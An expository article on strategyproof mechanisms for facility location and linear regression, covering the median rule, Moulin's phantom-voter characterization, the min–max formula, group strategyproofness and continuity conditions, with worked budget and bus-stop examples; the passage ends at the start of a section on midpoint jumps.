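# Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location and Regression

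## The problem: reports from people who care about the result

A strategyproof mechanism is a rule for combining people's reports under which nobody can gain by misreporting. The idea comes from social choice theory and mechanism design, the parts of economics that study collective decisions and the rules for making them. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have also applied it to statistics and machine learning, where the reports are data and the result is a fitted model. Most work on settings without money has focused on two problems. In facility location, a planner asks people where they are along a line and then chooses where to put something they will all use, such as a library. In regression, an analyst collects one number from each person and fits a formula that predicts those numbers from public facts. In both problems, the result affects the people who report the numbers, and some of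 them may prefer a different one.

Three members of a club must agree on its yearly budget. Their ideal figures, in thousands, are 30, 40 and 50. If the club averages the reports and everyone is truthful, the budget is 40. The first member can bring it down to 30 by reporting 0, since 0, 40 and 50 average to 30. If the club instead takes the median, the middle report, truthful reports again give 40, but the first member can't gain by lying. Any report up to 40 leaves the median unchanged, and a higher one moves it further from 30. Similarly, the third member can change the median only by reporting less than 40, which moves it further from 50.

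Members can still manipulate the average in a larger club. Each of n reports has a weight of 1/n, so a member who wants to shift the average by some amount has to misstate their figure by n times as much. In a club of a thousand, a member who wants the budget ten lower reports a figure ten thousand too low. A cap on reports limits the shift, but members still have a reason to misreport. Without a cap, they can keep exaggerating in response to each other indefinitely. The third member can answer the report of 0 with 110, which brings the average to 50, and the first can then report −60, which brings it back to 30.

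### The terms

An *agent* is a person or organization that holds one private number and reports a number, which may differ from the private one. A *mechanism*, or rule, is a fixed function that turns the reports into an outcome, which can be a location, several locations or a fitted model. The average and the median are both mechanisms for the club. Agents may know exactly how the function works.

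A mechanism is *strategyproof* if no agent can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, write this out for a facility on a line. Agent i is at xᵢ, the rule f places the facility at f(x) when the reports are x, and the agent's cost is the distance |f(x) − xᵢ|. The rule is strategyproof if, for every set of reports x, every agent i and every false report xᵢ′,

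|f(x) − xᵢ| ≤ |f(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ) − xᵢ|,

where x₋ᵢ stands for the reports of everyone else. The inequality has to hold for every x₋ᵢ, including reports that are themselves lies, so an agent need not guess what the others hold or whether they are honest. It is a weak inequality, however. Under the median the first club member can report 12 instead of 30 and lose nothing. Strategyproofness removes the gain from lying and does not by itself make the truth strictly better.

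A mechanism is *group strategyproof* if no coalition can misreport in a way that benefits at least one member and harms none. The median is also group strategyproof. A coalition can pull the budget below 40 only if someone whose ideal is 40 or more reports less than 40, and that person ends up further from their ideal. Some authors use a weaker definition. Procaccia and Tennenholtz rule out only coalitions in which every member strictly gains, on the ground that without side payments an agent who gains nothing has no incentive to join.

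An agent has *single-peaked preferences* if they have one best point and like outcomes less as these move away from it in either direction. An office worker with such preferences whose ideal temperature is 21 degrees prefers 20 to 18, and 23 to 26. The definition doesn't determine whether they prefer 18 or 23, because these lie on opposite sides of the peak, and a worker who hates the heat may well choose 18. *Distance preferences* (also called symmetric single-peaked) are the special case in which only the distance from the best point matters. The worker must then prefer 23, which is two degrees off, to 18, which is three degrees off.

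If agents could rank the outcomes in any order, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s would apply. It shows that a deterministic strategyproof rule that can produce three or more outcomes must be a dictatorship, meaning that one agent's ranking determines the outcome. The median avoids this result only because the restriction to a single peak rules out some rankings.

When preferences are narrowed further, to distance preferences, more rules are strategyproof. For example, a rule for a single agent might return whichever of 0 and 10 is nearer to the report. An agent with distance preferences always does best by reporting the truth. An agent whose preferences are only single-peaked might have a peak at 4 but prefer 10 to 0, and would then report 9. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, characterized the strategyproof rules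 for distance preferences and found a strictly larger class than Hervé Moulin had found in 1980 for single-peaked preferences in general. Whether a rule is strategyproof, or is the only one that is, therefore depends on which preferences are allowed.

The rate at which an agent's displeasure grows with distance matters less. An agent whose displeasure is proportional to the error and one whose displeasure is proportional to its square rank all outcomes that are certain in the same way, so a deterministic rule that is strategyproof for one is strategyproof for the other. They can disagree when the rule is randomized, because they weigh a small chance of a large error differently.

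### Regression with reported labels

In the regression version, each agent supplies one data point, made up of *features*, which are public facts the agent cannot alter, and a *label*, which is a private number. In *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018) define a mechanism as a function that takes the reported labels, with the features given, and returns the coefficients of a linear formula, which gives a prediction at each agent's features. Each agent cares only about the prediction at their own point and has single-peaked preferences over it, with the peak at their true label. The definition makes no assumption about where the labels come from, so they need not follow a linear formula plus random noise.

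*Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) gives an example of agents who want a prediction to be close to the truth, rather than high or low. A system learns the capacities of service providers, such as internet routers, in order to divide tasks among them. More tasks bring a provider more revenue, but an overload is harmful, so each provider wants a load that matches its capacity. The paper also repeats an example from earlier work by Javier Perote and Juan Perote-Peña, in which a trade union sets a common hourly wage from each firm's hours, which are public, and its expected profitability, which is private. The more profitable workers may then exaggerate. But a worker who simply wants the highest possible wage fits the model badly, because that preference has no peak. A rule is strategyproof for such an agent only if the agent's own prediction does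 not depend on their report.

When agents care about different predictions, a strategyproof rule may not be group strategyproof. Moulin proved that the two conditions are equivalent when the rule chooses a single shared number and preferences are single-peaked. Chen and colleagues give an example where they differ, with two agents who have different features x₁ and x₂ and labels y₁ and y₂. The rule swaps the reported labels and returns the line through (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁). Each agent's prediction is the other's report, so neither can influence their own, and the rule is strategyproof. But if the labels differ and each agent reports the other's label, the line passes through both true points and both agents are strictly better off.

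With a small change, this rule satisfies the weak definition of group strategyproofness but not the strong one. Let the line pass through (x₁, 0) and (x₂, y₁), so that the first agent's prediction is always 0 and the second agent's is the first agent's report. If the first agent reports the second's true label, the second can gain and the first loses nothing, which violates the strong definition. The weak definition holds because no coalition can misreport in a way that benefits all its members.

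### One facility is regression with a constant

If all agents have the same features, or the formula contains only a constant term, every agent receives the same prediction c. Each agent wants c close to their own label, just as each resident of a street wants the library close to their own house. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* that fitting a constant is the same problem as placing one facility on a line, where each label is an agent's location and the fitted value is the facility's location.

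The two best-known ways of fitting a regression then become the two rules the club considered. *Least squares* chooses c to minimize the sum of the squared errors (c − yᵢ)². The derivative of that sum is 2Σ(c − yᵢ), which is zero only when c is the mean. *Least absolute deviations* chooses c to minimize the sum of the absolute errors |c − yᵢ|. Moving c slightly to the right increases the error of every agent on its left and decreases the error of every agent on its right by the same amount, so the sum is smallest when the same number of agents are on each side, which happens at the median. In the club, the total distance is 20 from the median, 40, and 21 from either 39 or 41.

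Least squares can therefore be manipulated in the same way as the mean. Dekel and colleagues show this with two agents whose true values are 2 and 0. The fitted constant is 1, but if the first agent reports 4, the constant becomes 2 and that agent's error falls to zero. Textbooks define the median of an even number of values as the average of the middle two. For two agents that is the mean, so the same lie works. With an even number of reports, the median is strategyproof only if the designer decides in advance always to take the lower of the two middle values or always the upper. Procaccia and Tennenholtz take the lower one. The choice doesn't affect the total distance, which is the same for every point between the two middle reports. The median belongs to a larger family of strategyproof rules, which add fixed values called phantoms to the reports before taking the median.

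### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is money. With payments, the designer could often keep the preferred outcome and charge agents for their influence on it. For the rule that puts the facility halfway between the two outermost agents, Procaccia and Tennenholtz charge each agent the distance between the location chosen with their report and the location chosen without it. The same charge removes the incentive to misreport when the club uses the average. Without the first member, the average would be 45. If that member is truthful, the budget is 40, which is 10 away from their ideal, and they pay 5, for a total of 15. If they report 0, the budget matches their ideal and they pay 15. No report can bring the total lower, since 30 and 45 are 15 apart. Dekel and colleagues note that coalitions can still manipulate the standard payment scheme, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism,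 because members can sometimes influence each other's payments so that all of them gain. And in many settings payments are ruled out, for ethical reasons in political decisions and for legal ones in organ donation.

The designer in the basic model also cannot check reports, and has no prior beliefs about the agents' numbers that would make an odd report stand out. In *What to Verify for Optimal Truthful Mechanisms without Money*, Ferraioli, Serafino and Ventre relax the first restriction for facility location. They look for the smallest set of lies that a designer would have to make impossible to get both truthful reports and a good outcome.

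The model assumes that agents can lie only about labels, not features. This is reasonable when a feature is the floor area of a house, but less so when it is a fact that people state about themselves. A separate line of work, mostly on classification, studies agents who misstate their features to get a better result. The basic model also gives each agent a single data point. This restriction matters because least absolute deviations stops being strategyproof once one agent controls several points.

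Finally, the basic model covers only agents who misreport to move the result. It assumes they know their number without effort and lose nothing by revealing it. If measuring the number takes effort, an agent may send a careless guess. If the number is sensitive, an agent may distort it for privacy, even when the fitted model does not affect them. Huang and colleagues point to research that handles both cases with payments.

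### Honesty is not enough

A rule that returns 40 whatever the members report is strategyproof, and even group strategyproof, since no report has any effect. It is also useless, because the club gets 40 even if all three members want 100. Strategyproofness does not exclude such rules, so the designer needs a second standard.

Economists have traditionally judged rules by yes-or-no conditions such as Pareto efficiency, which requires that no other outcome be at least as good for everyone and better for someone. The constant rule fails this condition. Procaccia and Tennenholtz proposed measuring the loss instead, using a tool from computer science called the *approximation ratio*. This is the rule's cost divided by the lowest possible cost, in the worst case over all inputs. A ratio of 1 means that ensuring honest reports does not raise the cost. The constant rule has no finite ratio, because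 when three members all want 100, the lowest possible cost is zero but the rule's cost is positive. For the same reason, a regression rule with a finite ratio must reproduce the labels exactly whenever some formula fits them perfectly.

The ratio depends on how error is measured. If it is measured by total distance, the median is both strategyproof and optimal, so its ratio is 1. If it is measured by the sum of squared errors, the usual standard in regression, the median can do worse than the mean. Suppose the third member's ideal is 80 instead of 50, so that the figures are 30, 40 and 80. The squared errors add up to 1,400 for the mean, which is now 50, and 1,700 for the median, which is still 40. The median's sum is about 21 percent higher. The total distance for the same figures is 50 for the median and 60 for the mean.

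## The median and Moulin's theorem, 1948 to 1980

The median first appeared in the theory of collective decisions as the winner of majority votes. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black considered a committee with an odd number of members choosing among motions that lie along a line, like the club's possible budgets. Every member has single-peaked preferences. The committee votes on each pair of motions and adopts the one that beats every other by a majority, if one exists. Black proved that such a motion exists and is the median of the members' best points.

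The median defeats any higher motion because more than half of the members have their best point at or below the median, and all of them prefer it to a motion further away on the same side. The members whose best point is at or above the median defeat any lower motion in the same way. In the club with ideals of 30, 40 and 50, the members who want 30 and 40 vote for 40 against 45, and those who want 40 and 50 vote for 40 against 35. An even number of members can leave two middle points, in which case Black gave one member the power to break the tie.

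Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) point out in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that the result fails when candidates differ in more than one respect. They give conditions under which the mean voter's favorite is still unbeatable if a challenger needs 64 percent of the votes to win.

### What the single peak rules out

Without single peaks, majority voting may have no winner even on a line. Suppose three members rank three budgets as follows.

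| Member | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Ben | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| Cara | 50 | 30 | 40 |

Ann and Cara prefer 30 to 40, Ann and Ben prefer 40 to 50, and Ben and Cara prefer 50 to 30, so every budget loses to another. This happens because Cara ranks the middle budget last. She might think that a project is worth doing properly or not at all.

A cycle like this also gives members a reason to lie. Suppose the club adopts the majority winner when there is one and otherwise falls back on 40. If everyone is truthful, the budget is 40, Cara's last choice. If Cara instead claims to like 30 best and 50 second, 30 beats both other budgets and she gets her second choice. Changing the fallback only changes who can gain by lying. If it is 30, Ben can get 50 by claiming to like it best, and if it is 50, Ann can get 40 by claiming to like it best.

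*One-dimensional mechanism design* (Moulin, 2017) credits Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson with observing in 1961 that the median of the best points is a strategyproof rule, and with conjecturing that no voting rule is strategyproof under general preferences. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) traces the observation about the median back to Black. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the conjecture in the 1970s for rules with at least three possible outcomes.

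With only two possible outcomes, a majority vote is strategyproof, because nobody gains by voting for the outcome they like less. The designer can't avoid the theorem by asking for something other than a ranking, such as points or grades. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived the theorem from a more general result about games in which agents may send any kind of message. If chance plays no role, only trivial games guarantee every player a best strategy regardless of what the others do.

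The theorem does not apply to the median because preferences are restricted to a single peak. This restriction excludes most rankings when there are many budgets. Four of the six ways to rank three budgets are single-peaked, and the other two put the middle budget last. With ten budgets, only 512 of the 3,628,800 rankings are single-peaked.

In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) asked which rules are strategyproof under this restriction when agents report only their best point. He found a family of rules that includes the median. Every member that treats agents alike and is Pareto efficient is the median of the agents' reports and some fixed ballots, with fewer fixed ballots than agents. One can build up to this result from the single-agent case.

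### One agent, with the other reports fixed

An agent's *option set* is the set of outcomes the agent can bring about by changing their own report while everyone else's reports stay fixed. If two club members report 40 and 50 and the rule is the median, the third member's option set is every number from 40 to 50. Under the average it is the whole line, because the third member can produce any budget with some report. Weymark traces the use of option sets to several papers of the early 1980s and its popularity to a 1990 article by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg, so the argument that follows is more recent than Moulin's own.

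A strategyproof rule must give the agent their best point in the option set. If the set contained a point better than the outcome of a truthful report, the agent could get it by reporting something else. Conversely, an agent who always gets the best point in the set cannot gain by lying, because the set depends only on what the others report. The average is not strategyproof because a member's option set is the whole line, so the rule would have to give that member exactly the budget they want, which it generally does not.

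The option set must include its own end points. If it consisted of all numbers below 50, a member who wanted 60 would have no best point, since another report would always produce a slightly higher budget.

The set also cannot have gaps if agents report only their best points and the rule must work for every single-peaked preference. Suppose it contains 0 and 10 and nothing in between, as it does under the rule that returns whichever of the two is nearer. Two agents with a best point at 4 may disagree about whether 0 or 10 is better, but both report 4 and get the same outcome. The one who prefers the other outcome can get it by reporting it as their best point, because a strategyproof rule must give 0 to anyone whose best point is 0 and 10 to anyone whose best point is 10. Weymark proves more generally that a strategyproof rule for single-peaked preferences depends only on the best points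 if and only if its possible outcomes have no gaps. Gaps are possible when agents report more than their best points, or when they all have distance preferences.

The option set is therefore an interval, running from a lower limit l to an upper limit h, either of which may be infinite. An agent whose best point y lies inside the interval gets y. An agent whose best point lies outside gets the nearer end, since with a single peak every step towards y is an improvement. In both cases the outcome is the median of three numbers:

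outcome = med(y, l, h) = min{h, max{y, l}}.

The limits l and h are the agent's *influence bounds*. They may depend on the other agents' reports but not on y. Any rule that has this form for every agent is strategyproof.

The rest of the theory relies on two consequences of this formula. First, raising a report never lowers the outcome. Second, if an agent's report is below the outcome, lowering it further changes nothing, because the outcome is already at the agent's lower bound. Likewise, raising a report that is already above the outcome changes nothing.

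### Phantoms

Now consider all n agents at once, on a scale with a bottom and a top. Suppose the rule is *anonymous*, meaning that swapping two agents' reports never changes the outcome. Let pₖ be the outcome when k agents report the top of the scale and the rest report the bottom. The n + 1 numbers from p₀ to pₙ never decrease as k grows, because raising a report never lowers the outcome.

These numbers determine the whole rule. For any set of reports and any point z on the scale, the outcome is at least z exactly when pₖ is at least z, where k is the number of reports at or above z.

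If the outcome is at least z, moving the k reports at or above z to the top can't lower it. The remaining reports are below z and therefore below the outcome, so moving them to the bottom changes nothing. The outcome is now pₖ, so pₖ is at least z. If the outcome is instead below z, moving the reports below z to the bottom can't raise it. The other k reports are above the outcome, so moving them to the top changes nothing, and pₖ is below z. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) builds its account of strategyproof rules on the same step of replacing moderate reports with extreme ones.

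The median of the n reports and the n + 1 values p₀, …, pₙ passes exactly the same test. It is the middle one of 2n + 1 numbers, so it is at least z when at least n + 1 of them are. The reports contribute k of these. The values p₀, …, pₙ contribute the remaining n + 1 − k exactly when pₖ, and therefore every later one, is at least z. Since the outcome and this median are at least z for exactly the same values of z, they are equal:

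f(x) = med(x₁, …, xₙ, p₀, …, pₙ).

This is Moulin's theorem for anonymous rules. The converse is easy to check. Removing one agent's report y leaves 2n numbers, and the outcome is the median of y and the middle two, which are the agent's influence bounds. If the scale has no ends, each pₖ is the limit of the outcome as the extreme reports move further out, and some may be infinite.

Moulin called the added values fixed ballots. The name *phantoms* comes from Kim Border and James Jordan, who in 1983 interpreted them as the best points of phantom voters. The designer has to choose the phantoms before seeing the reports. If the designer instead places a single phantom at the average of two agents' reports, the median of the three numbers is that average, which either agent can manipulate.

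Suppose three people live along a road marked from 0 to 10 and must choose a site for a bus stop. The four phantoms are 0, 4, 6 and 10. If the residents report 0, 1 and 9, the reports and phantoms in order are 0, 0, 1, 4, 6, 9 and 10, and the stop goes at the median, 4. For the resident at 9, the other six numbers are 0, 0, 1, 4, 6 and 10, and the middle two, 1 and 4, are the influence bounds. This resident can move the stop anywhere between 1 and 4, and reporting truthfully puts it at 4, the closest of these points to 9. The residents at 0 and 1 each have influence bounds of 4 and 6, so neither can bring the stop any closer.

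Without phantoms, the median would put the stop at 1. The total distance would fall from 12 to 9, but the sum of squared distances would rise from 50 to 65. The least-squares location is the average, where that sum is about 48.7. For these reports, the phantoms bring the median closer to the average, and later research on the accuracy of strategyproof rules uses evenly spaced phantoms for this purpose.

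The same rule can be run as a series of votes on whether to move the stop further along, starting at 0. Moving it takes at least one vote in favor up to 4, at least two between 4 and 6, and all three beyond 6. If the residents are at 0, 1 and 9, only the one at 9 wants to go past 4, so the stop goes at 4. Hellwig (2021), in *Social Choice in Large Populations with Single-Peaked Preferences*, describes strategyproof rules this way, with the condition that the number of votes needed never falls as the outcome rises.

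Some legislatures already use something similar. In successive voting, the usual procedure in European parliaments, the chair puts the alternatives to a vote one at a time until one passes. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2014) show in *Optimal Voting Rules* that this procedure can reproduce the outcome of any strategyproof rule that is anonymous and respects unanimous wishes, if the required majority may differ from one alternative to the next.

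### Choosing the phantoms

Requiring a Pareto efficient outcome gives the designer less freedom. With single-peaked preferences, an outcome is efficient exactly when it lies between the lowest and highest best points. Outside that range, everyone would prefer to move to the nearest best point, and inside it any move makes someone worse off. So if everyone reports the bottom of the scale, the outcome must be the bottom, which fixes p₀ there. Likewise, pₙ must be at the top. These two phantoms cancel out in the median, leaving the designer n − 1 to choose, which matches the requirement in Moulin's statement that there be fewer fixed ballots than agents. Any choice of these n − 1 phantoms gives an efficient outcome, because the median is the nth smallest of 2n − 1 numbers, so at least one report is at or below it and at least one is at or above it.

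If p₀ is above the bottom or pₙ is below the top, they limit the outcomes instead. A club whose statutes require a budget between 20 and 60 can set p₀ to 20 and pₙ to 60. When all the members want the same budget, the rule returns that budget if it lies between the limits and the nearer limit otherwise.

Many familiar rules are special cases. The table shows how to obtain several of them for three agents on the scale from 0 to 10, and where each rule puts the bus stop when the reports are 0, 1 and 9.

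| Rule | Phantoms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0, 0, 10, 10 | 1 |
| Lowest report | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0 |
| Highest report | 0, 10, 10, 10 | 9 |
| Phantoms at 4 and 6 | 0, 4, 6, 10 | 4 |
| Status quo of 5 | 0, 5, 5, 10 | 5 |
| Median limited to 2–8 | 2, 2, 8, 8 | 2 |
| Always 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 |

To choose the kth smallest of n reports, a designer puts k of the n + 1 phantoms at the top and the rest at the bottom. The status quo rule puts all n − 1 free phantoms at one point, the status quo. Moulin's 2017 paper describes it as the generalized median most biased towards that point. The outcome leaves the status quo only if all agents want to move it in the same direction, and it then moves to the nearest report. With a status quo of 5, reports of 6, 7 and 9 give 6, while reports of 4, 7 and 9 give 5.

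When the number of agents is even, taking the lower of the two middle reports is strategyproof but favors one side. The designer can instead put one phantom at some point b and divide the others equally between the two ends. The outcome is then the point between the two middle reports that is closest to b. For two agents this is med(x₁, x₂, b). If b is 5, reports of 2 and 9 give 5, and reports of 7 and 9 give 7.

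### Rules that treat agents differently

A dictatorship is strategyproof but not anonymous, so it does not fit the phantom formula. Moulin's most general theorem covers such rules as well. Instead of one parameter for each number of agents, it has one for each group of agents. Let a(S) be the outcome when the members of group S report the bottom of the scale and everyone else reports the top. Then

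f(x) = min over all groups S of max{a(S), highest report in S}.

For the empty group the expression in braces is just a(∅), the highest outcome that the rule can produce. This is the *min–max formula*.

Each term is an upper bound that the members of S can enforce on the outcome. If their reports stay fixed and everyone else's move to the top, the outcome can't fall. If the new outcome is above every report in S, moving those reports to the bottom doesn't change it, so it equals a(S). Otherwise it is no higher than the highest report in S. The original outcome therefore can't exceed the larger of a(S) and the highest report in S.

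The cap for the group S of agents whose reports are at or below the outcome always equals the outcome. Everyone else reports above the outcome, so moving their reports to the top doesn't change it. If the highest report in S equals the outcome, so does the cap, because moving the reports in S to the bottom can't raise the outcome. If all the reports in S are below the outcome, moving them to the bottom doesn't change it, so a(S) and the cap both equal the outcome.

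If one agent is a dictator, a(S) is the bottom of the scale for groups that include that agent and the top for all other groups. In a less extreme case, a club sets its budget at the median of three reports, except that the budget cannot exceed 50 or the treasurer's figure, whichever is higher. This rule differs from the median only in that a(S) is 50, instead of the top, when S is the treasurer alone. If the other two members want 70 and 80, the budget is 50 when the treasurer wants 45, and 60 when the treasurer wants 60. None of the three can do better by lying.

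The general min–max formula needs 2ⁿ parameters. With 20 agents that is 1,048,576, while an anonymous rule needs 21 phantoms. Moulin proved the two theorems separately. Weymark showed how to derive the phantom formula from the min–max formula and filled in many details missing from Moulin's proof of the min–max formula.

Weymark's derivation starts from the fact that the median of 2n + 1 numbers is the highest of the n + 1 lowest, so it is the smallest of the maxima of all sets of n + 1 of the numbers. The derivation applies this to n reports and n + 1 phantoms. If a set of n + 1 numbers contains the reports of a group S and no other reports, it also contains n + 1 − |S| phantoms, where |S| is the size of the group. For a given S, the maximum is smallest when these are the lowest phantoms. The highest of them is the outcome when |S| agents report the bottom and the rest report the top. In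 an anonymous rule that outcome is a(S), so the median and the min–max formula agree.

For the residents at 0, 1 and 9 with phantoms at 4 and 6, a(S) is 10 for the empty group, 6 for any one resident, 4 for any two and 0 for all three. The caps are 6, 6 and 9 for the single residents, 4 for the residents at 0 and 1 together, and 9 for every other group of two or more. The lowest cap is 4, which is the same site as before.

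### Coalitions

Every rule in Moulin's families is also group strategyproof, even under the strong definition. Suppose truthful reports lead to an outcome w, and a coalition tries to raise it. Every member must have a best point above w, since anyone else would lose from the change. Each member's truthful report is therefore above the outcome, so the outcome is at that member's upper influence bound. When one member switches to a false report, the outcome stays the same or falls. The next member's truthful report is still above the outcome, so that switch can't raise it either, and the same goes for the rest of the coalition. The same argument in reverse shows that a coalition can't gain by lowering the outcome.

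In the bus stop example, the residents at 0 and 1 both want the stop closer to them than 4. Even if they both report 0, the median of 0, 0, 9, 4 and 6 is still 4. They are a majority, but with these phantoms any one resident can keep the stop at 4 or above by reporting 4 or more.

*Individual versus group strategy-proofness* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2009) gives general conditions on preferences under which individual and group strategyproofness are equivalent. Single-peaked preferences meet these conditions. So do single-dipped preferences, where an agent has a worst point and likes outcomes more as they move away from it, as residents might with the site of a waste dump.

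The equivalence requires a finite number of agents. Hellwig studies a model with a continuum of agents, each too small to affect the outcome, so every anonymous rule is individually strategyproof, even one that provides less of a public good when everyone wants more of it. A coalition could manipulate that rule by understating what its members want. Hellwig therefore imposes group strategyproofness and derives a version of the generalized median for large populations.

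It also matters that the agents are choosing a single number. Suppose three club members must set budgets for a playground, a library and a pool. Each wants to spend 1 on a different project and nothing on the other two, and prefers budgets closer to this ideal in straight-line distance. If the club takes the median for each project, all three budgets are 0, because each project has two members who want nothing spent on it. No member can gain by lying alone. But if all three report that they want to spend a third on each project, the club will set those budgets, and each member ends up about 0.82 from their ideal instead of 1.

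## Continuity and monotonicity: which conditions are needed, 1983 to 2023

The formula med(y, l, h) gives the outcome for one agent under a strategyproof rule while the other reports stay fixed. To test a rule with it, a designer first has to find the influence bounds l and h. The condition also has a second form that does not mention them. Let g(y) be the outcome when the agent reports y. The rule is strategyproof for this agent exactly when g is continuous and every report y is of at least one of two kinds:

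- *exact*, meaning that g(y) = y and the agent gets what they report, or
- *flat*, meaning that g has the same value for all reports close to y.

In regression, g(y) is the prediction at the agent's own features, and the condition is the same.

One direction of the proof is short, because med(y, l, h) equals y when y is between l and h, is constant below l and constant above h, and has no jumps.

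For the other direction, suppose that g meets the condition, and take a longest possible stretch of reports with no exact report in it. Every report in the stretch is flat, so the outcome is a constant c. If the stretch has an end, the report there is exact and by continuity its outcome is c, so the end is c. The stretch therefore can't have two ends. It also can't cover the whole line, because the report c would then produce the outcome c and be exact. So each stretch has one end and extends without limit in the other direction. There are at most two such stretches, a lower one that ends at some l and an upper one that starts at some h. The outcome is l on the lower stretch and h on the upper one, and every report in between is exact, so g(y) = med(y, l, h).

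A designer who has checked continuity and the two kinds of report does not need to check monotonicity separately, because med(y, l, h) never falls as y rises.

The table tests four rules for a single agent. The average is the club's budget when the other two members report 40 and 50.

| Outcome for a report y | Continuous | Never falls as y rises | Flat or exact | Who gains by lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
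| Average, (y + 90)/3 | yes | yes | no | An agent at 30 gets 40, and can get 30 by reporting 0 |
| 0 below ½, otherwise y | no | yes | yes | An agent at 0.4 gets 0, and can get 0.5 by reporting 0.5 |
| y up to 10, otherwise 0 | no | no | yes | An agent at 12 gets 0, and can get 10 by reporting 10 |
| med(y, 40, 50) | yes | yes | yes | Nobody |

The average is continuous and monotone but not strategyproof. Changing one of n reports moves the average by 1/n of that change, so no report is flat, and a report is exact only when it equals the average of the others. The two rules with jumps are not strategyproof either, although every report is flat or exact. One of them is not monotone, so the flat-or-exact condition implies monotonicity only if it also requires continuity.

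A rule for many agents is strategyproof when the condition holds for each agent and for every set of reports by the others. As one agent's report changes, the outcome either moves with it by the same amount or stays fixed, so no agent can move the outcome by more than they change their report. Jennings and colleagues use this bound to prove that a strategyproof rule is continuous in all the reports together. If each of n agents changes their report by at most δ/n, the outcome changes by at most δ.

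### Uncompromising rules

In *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters* (working paper 1981, journal article 1983), Border and Jordan call a rule *uncompromising* if an agent whose report is above the outcome can change it to any other number at or above the outcome without affecting the outcome, and likewise below. The outcome doesn't shift to accommodate a more extreme report, so nobody gains by exaggerating.

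In 1954 the Iranian Consortium, a group of oil companies, adopted a procedure for setting Iran's total yearly output. Each company voted for a level, with a weight equal to its fixed share of the output. The consortium chose the highest level that companies with at least 70 percent of the weight had voted to meet or exceed. Suppose four companies with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent vote for 100, 120, 90 and 150. Companies with 80 percent of the weight want at least 100, and only 40 percent want more, so the output is 100. The company that wants 120 can't raise the output by voting for 500, and if it votes for 95, the output falls to 95.

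Border and Jordan proved that every uncompromising rule is strategyproof for all single-peaked preferences. They also proved that, conversely, a strategyproof rule must be uncompromising if it respects unanimity, meaning that the outcome is x whenever everyone reports x. This converse holds even if strategyproofness is required only for distance preferences, which is a weaker condition.

The proof starts with an agent at y, above the outcome w, who instead reports some y′ between w and y. Call the new outcome w′. An agent at y′ could get w by reporting y, so w′ must be at least as close to y′ as w is, which puts it in the interval from w to 2y′ − w. An agent at y could get w′ by reporting y′, so w′ can't be closer to y than w is, which excludes every point strictly between w and 2y − w. Since y′ is smaller than y, the only point left is w. The outcome therefore stays the same when an agent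 moves their report towards it without passing it.

Unanimity prevents the outcome from jumping when a report moves away from it. The outcome can't lie above every report, because everyone could then move up to the highest report without changing the outcome, which would violate unanimity. If the outcome jumps when the agent with the highest report raises it just past some point q, distance preferences allow a jump only from the old outcome w to the mirror image of w on the other side of q. That point is above the agent's report, and so above every report, which is impossible. For the other agents, Border and Jordan first lower the higher reports one at a time, until a jump would again land above every report.

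An uncompromising rule is continuous, and each of its finite influence bounds is either another agent's report or a phantom. In the bus stop example, the resident at 9 could move the stop anywhere between 1 and 4, where one limit was a neighbor's location and the other a phantom. Border and Jordan picture an agent carrying the chosen point until the agent hands it to another voter or to a phantom.

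The function has a corner at each of these handovers, because the outcome follows the report up to the bound and then stops changing. Border and Jordan conclude that the only uncompromising rules that are differentiable everywhere are dictatorships and constants. If the outcome must be a smooth function of each agent's report, each of these functions is either constant or equal to that agent's report. The outcome can't equal two different reports, so at most one agent can affect it. Smoothing the corners of a median would therefore give some agent a reason to lie.

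The same conditions apply to rules that choose several numbers if an agent's preferences about one number do not depend on the others. Border and Jordan show that for such preferences, called *separable*, a strategyproof rule that respects unanimity must choose each number by its own one-dimensional strategyproof rule. If agents may also have preferences in which the numbers interact slightly, as when a member wants less spent on a library the more the pool costs, the only strategyproof rules that respect unanimity are dictatorships.

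A tree is a road network without loops. *Strategyproof Facility Location Mechanisms on Discrete Trees* (Filimonov and Meir, 2021) considers rules for agents with distance preferences that can put the facility at any point of a tree. Such a rule is strategyproof if and only if each move by one agent either leaves the facility in place or moves it along part of that agent's path, in the same direction. On a single road, this is the flat-or-exact condition.

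### Continuity in place of best points

Moulin assumed that agents report only their best points. Ching (1998, usually cited as 1997), in *Strategy-Proofness and "Median Voters"*, proved that continuity can replace this assumption. If agents instead report full continuous single-peaked preferences, including how they compare outcomes on opposite sides of their best points, the strategyproof and continuous rules are the same ones Moulin found, and they use only the best points.

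This is because a continuous strategyproof rule can't have gaps in any option set. Suppose an agent can bring about 0 and 10 but nothing in between. The agent's best point is 4, and they prefer 0 to 10 at first. Their preferences then change little by little until they prefer 10. A strategyproof rule must always give them the better of the two, so at some moment the outcome jumps from 0 to 10, although their preferences have hardly changed. Without gaps, the outcome is med(y, l, h), which depends on the best point alone.

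*On strategy-proofness and single-peakedness: median-voting over intervals* (Protopapas, 2018) studies rules that select a range of alternatives instead of a single one. Strategyproof rules that use only agents' best points are again generalized medians. In this setting, continuity can replace the restriction to best points only if agents can also bring about every possible outcome.

### Jumps at the midpoint

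When agents have distance preferences, each agent's best point determines their whole preference, so asking only for best points loses no information. Continuity is then an extra restriction that some strategyproof rules do not meet.

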